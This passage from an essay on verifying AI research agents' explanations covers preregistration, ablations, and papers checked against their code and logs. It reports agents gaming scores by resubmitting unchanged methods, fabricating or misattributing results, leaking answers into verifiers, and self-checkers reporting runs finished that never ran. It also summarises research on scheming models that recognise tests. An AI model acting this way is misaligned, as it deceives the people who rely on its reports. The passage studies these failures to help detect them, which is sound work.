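If an agent predicts a "substantial" improvement, it can decide afterwards what counts as substantial. A numerical threshold prevents this, but the choice of number can still be arbitrary, and a measured difference of 6 points would pass a threshold of 5 but fail one of 8. The agent should therefore justify the threshold in the registration. When two explanations predict different values, the midpoint is a sensible default if the measurement is equally noisy under both. The agent should also commit to the number of runs and to whether the average or the lower end of its confidence interval has to pass the threshold.

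Unreported failures can make even strict predictions worthless. Suppose an agent registers ten independent predictions from a false explanation, and each has a 20% chance of coming true anyway. There is an 89% chance that at least one does, and the agent can report only that one. Registering all predictions in one place and publishing every outcome prevents this. Kanke ran even the proposals that agents ranked last, and released all 415 proposals with their forecasts and outcomes.

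Repeated runs of the same method need a similar rule. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting their average prevents this, which a frozen paper cannot do because its text is the same for every run.

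### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as studies of how language models bargain or make estimates. Most of it would also suit experiments that agents run themselves. Researchers record the exact model version, the settings, the full text of the prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. They also state which responses they will exclude and confirm that they have not begun collecting data.

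To show why so much detail is necessary, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro varied the model, prompt, question and other reasonable choices to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some versions, the models showed stronger anchoring than people typically do. In others, they showed none or the reverse. A researcher who ran many versions and reported only one could have reached almost any conclusion.

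Some economists have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages a researcher from trying versions until one works. This seems right, and it applies even more to an agent that can run hundreds of experiments in a weekend.

A harder objection is that researchers can explore first and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. People can lie about this, but a research agent's history is easier to check, provided the system logs every run and the agent cannot edit the log.

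The template allows exploration as long as researchers label it. They may also register a study in stages, with rules for what they will change after a pilot. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they must list all of them beforehand and report every result.

These rules mainly guard against selective searching and reporting. The parts of the template that Vaccaro describes have no entry for what a rival explanation predicts, so a study could follow all of them and still register a result that every explanation predicts. For a mechanism claim, the template needs entries for the strongest rival and for the result that each explanation predicts.

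## Agent papers and traces: fabricated and untested explanations

A registered prediction is of little use if the agent never runs the experiment or misdescribes it. Agents' explanations can have three faults. First, an explanation can be honest but false. The agents in Eulig's particle-detector study ran their simulations and reported real measurements, but they misunderstood what had produced those measurements. Second, an explanation can be untested, though possibly true, because the agent never ran anything that could have counted against the cause it named. Third, an explanation can rest on an experiment that the agent never ran, or on code that does something other than what the paper describes. Critics usually call this fabrication, although the agent may have lost track of its own work.

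### Papers checked against their code and logs

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' papers don't match the work the agents did. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. An agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agent had to submit a paper with its own code and logs. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

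The 135 papers were judged against three gates. The integrity gate required a paper to contain no fabrication and no unverifiable claims. The completeness gate required all necessary files and records, and the sufficiency gate required the work to meet the scientist's conditions for success. Only 21 papers passed the integrity gate: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. One of the 21 also passed the completeness gate, and none passed all three.

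Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) breaks the released verdicts down by criterion. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they described their code correctly and 26% of the checks on which experiments the agent had run. Some of these failures matter more to an explanation than others. In one case, the paper described a term in a model that the final simulation never applied, so any explanation that credits the term must be wrong. In another, the agent claimed an "identical schedule" for conditions whose schedules differed, so that difference could explain the results instead. In a third, the paper reported 400 rounds of training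 but the logs recorded 320, which may not affect the explanation.

The gates were also strict, since a paper had to meet all of about 18 integrity criteria. An agent that met each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail on about three papers in ten (1 − 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.30). GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the criteria and failed on four of 15 papers. Six of the other agents met only 54–67% and failed on every paper.

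Agents' own checks can miss gaps in their experiments. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. Its completion checker took the list of runs from the same script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned runs were missing. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found that agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them.

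A few integrity criteria require the agent to test an explanation. In a task on colour vision, the agent must find out whether diminishing returns in perceived colour differences follow the eye's cone channels. It must compare this explanation with five other ways of describing colour, and the paper fails on integrity if the agent omits or weakens any of them. Most requirements to test an explanation belong to the sufficiency gate instead. For a training method meant to need fewer random probes, for example, a scientist asked for an ablation that separates the effect of using fewer probes from the effect of drawing them differently. Across all tasks, the judge found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 papers.

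### Checking the judge

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, a language model that was also one of the agents under test. It graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if the judge marked it as met at least three times. In a sample of 52 submissions, the judge gave 86.5% the same integrity verdict all four times.

Lee and colleagues also had the scientists criticise some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal, and with about 80% of the major weaknesses that its criteria covered. This agreement is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems, because if most of the comments were negative, a judge that failed every paper would have agreed with most of them too. The scientists also did not assess integrity separately, so their comments can't confirm the judge's verdicts on fabrication.

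Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so bias towards its own maker probably doesn't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's verdicts. Nobody has settled which judge was right where they disagreed. The figure of 21 papers therefore depends on the judge, although a more lenient one would still have failed many.

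### Real numbers in the wrong place

A reported number can contradict the logs without being invented. Two researchers on the follow-up study labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found that 211 were reported results. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six were missing from the files. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed.

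Attributing a score to the wrong version of a system can ruin the evidence for a mechanism. One paper reported an error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs, but the figure came from a version with a learned encoder. Another reported the baseline's score as the proposed method's. An ablation compares two versions, so one misattributed score can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

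Searching the files for a reported number doesn't catch this error, because the number is there. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers therefore wrote a program that also compares words. If C is the set of words around a number in the paper, and E is the set of words that label a matching entry in the files, then

score = |C ∩ E| / √( |C ∪ E| × |C| )

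Suppose the text around the number has six words, the label has five, and three appear in both. Together they contain eight different words, so the score is 3/√48, or 0.43. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of up to ten false values close to it. The human labels confirmed 78 of the 85 certified numbers. But the program certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

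The study covers only numbers. If an agent writes that an ablation confirmed its explanation but gives no figures, the program has nothing to trace.

### Hypotheses without tests

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines what agents do before they write anything up. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, including identifying ions in a solution, inferring a hidden circuit and simulating molecules. The agents ran on models that are now old: GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

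The researchers analysed a sample of traces, the records of an agent's messages, actions and results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself one of the three models, annotated them. It labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and judgments in each trace, then drew links between them. A hypothesis without a link to a test counted as an untested claim.

| Share of traces with at least one case | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
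|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, an agent inferred from a spectrum that a molecule contained an acetyl group, then went on to measure the molecule's mass without testing the idea. In another, an agent obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, but guessed at structures one by one instead of using the list.

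The percentages are shares of traces, not of hypotheses, so they are easy to misread. If an agent proposes five hypotheses in a run and has an 86% chance of testing each, it will leave at least one untested in 53% of runs. An agent also has more chances to ignore evidence in a longer run. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used its tools most, had the highest rate of ignored evidence.

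An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so a low rate of revision isn't necessarily a fault either. A better measure is the share of traces in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. That share was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The annotation may also overstate the neglect. The annotating model was told to leave out a link when in doubt and saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a test that came much later. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of its labels, but they seem to have marked existing labels as right or wrong, which is a poor way to find missing links. The paper is also inconsistent about revision after refutation. Its detailed table gives 41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, while the text of the same appendix gives 4% and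 1%. The study is good evidence that these models often left hypotheses untested, but the exact rates are less reliable.

### Agents that corrected themselves in public

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, gives a more favourable picture. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms, with about two-thirds of the agents running on Claude models. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

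Some corrections came after another agent read the code. The agent editor of one laboratory's journal inspected three submissions and found that the code in each did not match the claims. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover. Soon after the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

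Referees that read only the text did much worse. They objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. They were therefore only 1.1 times as likely to raise the objection against a broken draft as against a corrected one. When another agent turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion.

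These agents were still poor at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. An agent that makes this mistake in an ablation will call a component useless when the agent has done too few runs to detect its effect.

The corrections show that agents can find and admit their own errors, at least where they get credit for negative results and other agents can inspect their code. They do not show that newer models test their explanations more often than the models in the trace study did. The tasks, incentives and models all differed, and Ríos-García and colleagues examined steps within a run, while the newer study counted public corrections. An agent could leave many hypotheses untested and still withdraw a claim when somebody challenges it. The count also leaves out errors nobody noticed. To compare the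 models fairly, researchers would have to run the new ones in the same eight domains and annotate their traces the same way.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. That claim rests on ratings by two Gemini models that read only the text. Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. The same study found that all 21 text-only judges it tested failed a simple check with scrambled text, so the ratings are weak evidence of rigour.

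### What a comparison of paper, code and logs can catch

Comparing the paper with the code and logs can reveal an ablation that never ran, a number from the wrong run, or a component missing from the code. The monitor that Chen and colleagues used on their agents' frozen papers made part of this comparison, checking each paper against its code. Logs can also reveal repeated runs that a write-up plays down, as in InnovationEval.

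Comparing a paper with its logs can also show that an explanation is untested. The checker works out which experiment could have refuted the explanation and looks for it in the logs. If the logs contain no such experiment, the explanation is neither confirmed nor refuted. A mismatch elsewhere in the paper does not make the explanation false either. An agent that misreports the number of training rounds may still be right about why its method works.

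How much the comparison catches also depends on how closely the checker reads the logs. Maier describes agents that plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. These errors occur when a program sends a service too many requests. A checker would have passed the plot if it only matched it to the output files, but it could have found the real cause by reading the error messages.

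Even a thorough comparison of a paper with its logs can miss an honest but false explanation. Three of Eulig's agents mistook an effect of brightness for a sharper front of light. A reader could use the logs to confirm that the agents had run the simulations, that their code computed the measure they described, and that their numbers came from the right runs, but these checks would not have revealed the mistake.

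In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the judge found the analysis or explanation inadequate in eight of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, but only four of the 15 failed the integrity gate. At least four papers therefore passed the gate as honest accounts of the work, even though the judge found that they didn't adequately analyse or explain the results.

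## When a score is enough, and how to combine the checks when it is not

Checking an explanation takes extra runs and expert time, and for many uses nobody needs the explanation. Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages by topic, and an agent's method gets 84% right on a large held-out sample. If next year's messages resemble this year's, the company can expect about 84%. Learning that the agent's explanation is false would not change that figure or the decision to use the method, so the company would have no reason to pay for a check.

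### The case for judging by the score

Eulig accepts in *Position* that for many applications, held-out data are a sufficient check and verifying the mechanism is a lot of extra work, provided that the method will run under the conditions in which it was tested. Bertran and colleagues strengthen this argument with their finding that ordinary agent search overfits little, which means the score is usually sound.

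Statisticians had this debate long before research agents existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained that most statisticians assumed a model of how nature produced the data and then drew conclusions from that model. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant, preferred to judge a model by its accuracy on a test set. One project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, was to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum (the pattern of fragments it breaks into). A decision tree built with 25,000 known compounds was right about 95% of the time, and the agency did not need a theory of why it worked.

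Insisting on a readable explanation can also reduce accuracy. On a letter-recognition dataset, a single decision tree, which a person can follow, misclassified 12.4% of the test examples. A forest of many trees voting together misclassified only 3.4%, but nobody can easily say how it reaches a decision. Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

Even a true explanation can predict worse than a false one. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the mathematics for a simple case. Suppose the truth is

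y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

and an analyst has to estimate β₁ and β₂ from n examples. Leaving out x₂ makes the model false, but it also spares the analyst the error of estimating β₂. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the false model predicts better on average whenever

n · β₂² < σ²

With β₂ = 0.1 and σ = 1, this holds for any sample of fewer than 100 examples. Shmueli also mentions that sailors kept navigating by Ptolemy's astronomy long after astronomers had shown it was wrong.

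Understanding may also cost more. In the benchmark by Geng and colleagues, GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted with nearly the same accuracy (41.9% and 42.9%), but Opus 5's mechanisms supported 36.2% of the scientific insights, compared with 25.9% for Sol's. A run cost $17.56 with Opus 5 and $2.23 with Sol. Better understanding doesn't account for all of the difference in cost, because the models' prices and settings also differ. Still, a buyer who only wanted predictions would choose Sol.

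### When the conditions change

In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician D. R. Cox conceded, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box may well be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where future conditions resemble the data. But people often want predictions for conditions that the data do not cover. Cox's examples were the future course of the vCJD epidemic in Britain and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

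In one of Chauhan's altered worlds, a pendulum's acceleration was proportional to sin θ · (1 + 0.4|θ|), where θ is the angle in radians. The agent reported a simpler law, in which acceleration is proportional to θ. But the law's errors on the two held-out tests were 0.0016 and 0.0068, far below the limit of 0.10.

The simple law does well because, between about 17 and 74 degrees, the true expression divided by θ stays between 1.10 and 1.18. At 143 degrees the ratio is 0.48, so a law fitted to moderate swings would overstate the acceleration by a factor of about 2.4. The agent's law is good enough for predicting moderate swings, but anyone predicting large ones has to know that it is wrong, and no number of tests on moderate swings would reveal that.

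Explanations also help people decide what to try next. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) grants that a model can be extremely useful even if its physics is wrong, but adds that when a black box fails, people can only optimise it again. With a theory, a scientist can question the parts one at a time. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) similarly argues that scientists can debate a readable theory, extend it, and recognise when it is broken.

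These replies show that true explanations are valuable, but not that every explanation needs checking. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that scientists can safely use an opaque system to suggest hypotheses, because later tests supply the justification. An agent's explanation can also serve as a source of hypotheses. Cox noted that several false hypotheses in biology had led to important progress. A false explanation does little harm while readers treat it as a guess, but much more once they use it to decide where a method is safe to apply. Eulig draws the line in roughly the same place and asks for at least one check before anyone accepts a novel scientific claim, not a full audit of everything an agent produces.

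### Safety research without a final score

The outcome-only position requires an outcome that somebody can measure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan for research where the most important outcome can't be measured. Each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next is safe to deploy, and the end product is an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Researchers can't measure this directly by putting the agent where it could do serious harm and watching. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how far the results apply to deployment.

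Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because they have no clear criteria for a good answer and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. They conclude that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment. In most fields, later work corrects such mistakes, but here one could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system before anyone notices.

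In one example, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. If the model then behaves well, it may be honest or it may have recognised the test. The score would be the same either way, so it can't show which mechanism produced the good behaviour, even though the two predict very different conduct in deployment.

Mechanism also matters when researchers combine results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the agent is not scheming and a 45% chance if it is. Ten independent reassuring results would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in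 which case all the papers are as likely to reassure about a schemer as about an honest agent. The factor drops to

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10

Someone who began with a 10% probability of scheming should end at about 1.1%, not 0.01%. An eleventh paper built on the same theory would hardly change that estimate, but testing the theory could change it a lot.

The rest of the argument would hold even if every explanation were true, so checking mechanisms would not fix the problems it describes. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's bugs, and people who review a very large number of papers will miss more errors. An agent can also explain an experiment correctly but give it too much weight in the final assessment.

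The two remedies that Bowkis and colleagues discuss also differ in how much they rely on claims about mechanism. One is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. This requires either a theory of when skills carry over, which is a mechanism claim, or some way to grade the harder tasks. The other is scalable oversight, which tries to break a hard judgement into easier ones through methods such as debate between AI systems. It relies less on mechanism, but existing versions have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

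Mechanism checks are limited too, because researchers can separate honesty from test recognition only in a harmless situation that the model takes to be real. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so such tests are feasible now. But applying the results to much more capable models assumes that they use the same mechanism.

### The three checks compared

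| Check | What it can rule out | What it presupposes | Main cost | How an agent could pass without a true explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ablation | That the gain needs the credited component | Someone can remove the component and change nothing else | Repeated runs of each version | Put a useful change of settings inside the component, so that both disappear together |
| Pre-registered prediction | An explanation whose predicted result fails to appear | The explanation implies a result that would otherwise be unlikely | Little, if the experiment was planned anyway | Run an unlogged pilot first, or predict something that every rival implies |
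| Discriminating test | Rivals, or the claim itself, whose predictions fail | The true cause is on the list, and some condition separates it from the rest | New data or conditions, and expert time | Propose only weak rivals, or tune the method on data like the test's |

If developers reward agents for passing a check, and an agent tries hundreds of versions, some of the versions that pass will do so for the wrong reason, even if the agent didn't plan it.

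It usually makes sense to run the ablation first, because if the gain survives without the component, there is no need to ask how the component produces it. If the gain disappears, the investigator can use a discriminating test and pre-registration to check the stated reason. Pre-registration is best treated as a way of running the ablation and the discriminating test, since the investigator can register the expected result of either.

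### Who names the rivals

The agent knows its own code best, so it should propose rival explanations, but others should propose them too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists learn to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, even when they welcome a result, and that current agents do not reliably do this. Its evidence comes from Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that agents kept the same habits under every set of prompts and tools the researchers tried. The claim may be too strong for newer models.

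A simple precaution is to show a domain expert and models from other developers the code and the scores, but not the agent's explanation, and ask each what could have produced the gain. Their answers become the list of rival explanations. This list should not come from copies of the agent, because models from the same family may overlook the same rivals. Someone other than the agent then chooses the test and keeps the test data hidden until the agent's explanation is final.

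*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates part of this work. The system proposes mechanisms inside AI models and tests them. A separate verification agent checks whether every reported result traces to a completed experiment, then tests whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models.

In one study, Mechanist examined how a small language model, Pythia-1B, answers questions about what someone believes. A prompt might state that James thinks the World Cup final is in Los Angeles and ask what James thinks. Switching off one attention head, a component that passes information between words, lowered accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%. Switching off random heads instead had little effect, which rules out the possibility that any damage to the network would lower accuracy as much.

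The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the head copies an answer stated in the prompt. This explanation predicts the same drop, probably in other models too, so repeating the experiment more widely would not separate the two. A prompt about two people with different beliefs would be a better test, because the model then has to work out which stated answer belongs to whom. A verifier has to think of the copying explanation before it can choose that prompt.

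Wang and colleagues had human experts grade Mechanist's attempts to test the claims of 16 published papers. Mechanist scored between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code. This is good evidence that it runs experiments competently. But the claims were published findings, so the scores don't show how often it would reject a false mechanism. In the case studies, the agents that proposed, tested and verified hypotheses all ran on Claude Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.4 provided a separate review. Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and the evaluation criteria.

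Two other projects automate different parts of the checking. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent link every change of belief to specific evidence. A reader can then see whether any test could have counted against the explanation, though the agent still chooses the tests. The researcher Xiaoyan Bai describes a pipeline that checks whether an agent's experiments are coherent and reproducible and whether its understanding generalises.

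The verifier also needs testing, and Zhang and Li point out that most ways of evaluating AI scientists omit this. One could build methods that work for a known reason, attach a true explanation to half of them and a false one to the rest, and count how many of each the verifier accepts. If it accepted 90% of the true explanations and 60% of the false ones, its approval would raise the odds that an explanation is true by a factor of only 1.5.

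### A data filter from start to finish

In this invented example, an agent works on a company's message sorter, which trains on 100,000 labelled messages, some short chats and some long emails. The agent adds a filter that drops the 20,000 messages on which a small model makes the largest errors. Accuracy on held-out messages, most of which are chats, rises from 80% to 84%. The agent writes that the filter works "because it removes mislabelled examples".

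An engineer who has not seen this explanation reads the code and suggests two others. Training lasts for a fixed number of steps, so with fewer messages the model sees each one 25% more often, and the extra repetition may produce the gain. The filter also drops far more emails than chats, so the remaining training data look more like the test set.

The ablation replaces the filter with random deletion of the same number of emails and the same number of chats, so the share of wrong labels stays about the same as before deletion. Repetition and the mix of messages are exactly as they were with the filter. If removing wrong labels causes the gain, the gain should vanish in the ablation.

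To test the signed prediction, which states the direction of a change, people check and correct the labels of 10,000 training messages. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 83 hours. The engineer measures the filter's gain on these messages with the original labels and again with the corrected ones. The agent's explanation implies that the gain will shrink after correction, because there are no wrong labels left to remove. The agent registers a prediction that the gain will drop by more than 2 points, a threshold halfway between the 4-point drop its explanation implies and the zero drop implied by the rival explanations.

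Adding wrong labels and predicting a larger gain would take less work but would be much less informative, because a filter that can spot bad labels would help with the new ones regardless of what caused the original 4-point gain.

The held-out set that distinguishes the explanations contains only emails. Cleaner labels or more repetition should help with emails as much as with chats. If the filter works by making the training data more like chats, it should lower the score on emails, say by 2 points.

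| Test | Wrong labels removed | More repetition | Closer match to the test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from random deletion, same mix | 0 | +4 | +4 | +1.1 |
| Change in the filter's gain after correcting labels | −4 | 0 | 0 | −2.9 |
| Filter's gain on emails only | +4 | +4 | −2 | +2.4 |

Suppose ten runs of each version and large test sets give every result a standard error of about 0.3 points. None of the three explanations fits all the results on its own. Random deletion keeps 1.1 points of the 4-point gain, so removing wrong labels can't account for all of it. Correcting the labels removes 2.9 points, so the registered prediction came true. By both tests, wrong labels account for nearly three-quarters of the gain.

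The emails show where the rest comes from. If the other 1.1 points came from repetition, the gain on emails should still be about 4. If they came from a closer match to the test set, and the effects simply add up, it should be

2.9 − (1.1 / 4) × 2 ≈ 2.4

which is what the engineer measured. The conclusion is that the filter works mostly by removing wrong labels and partly by making the training data more like the test set, with no sign that repetition matters. The agent's explanation was largely right but incomplete.

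Some of the corrected messages may have been ambiguous, with labels that were inconsistent more than wrong, and none of the three tests distinguishes ambiguous messages from mislabelled ones. The conclusion also applies only to this training set and this share of wrong labels.

If the company sorts mostly chats, it could have used the filter based on the 84% alone. If it plans to sort mostly emails, the tests suggest dropping the worst 20% of the emails and the worst 20% of the chats separately instead. That would keep the original mix, and if the explanation is right, the gain should be about 3 points on both kinds of message. The engineer can record that prediction before the next run.
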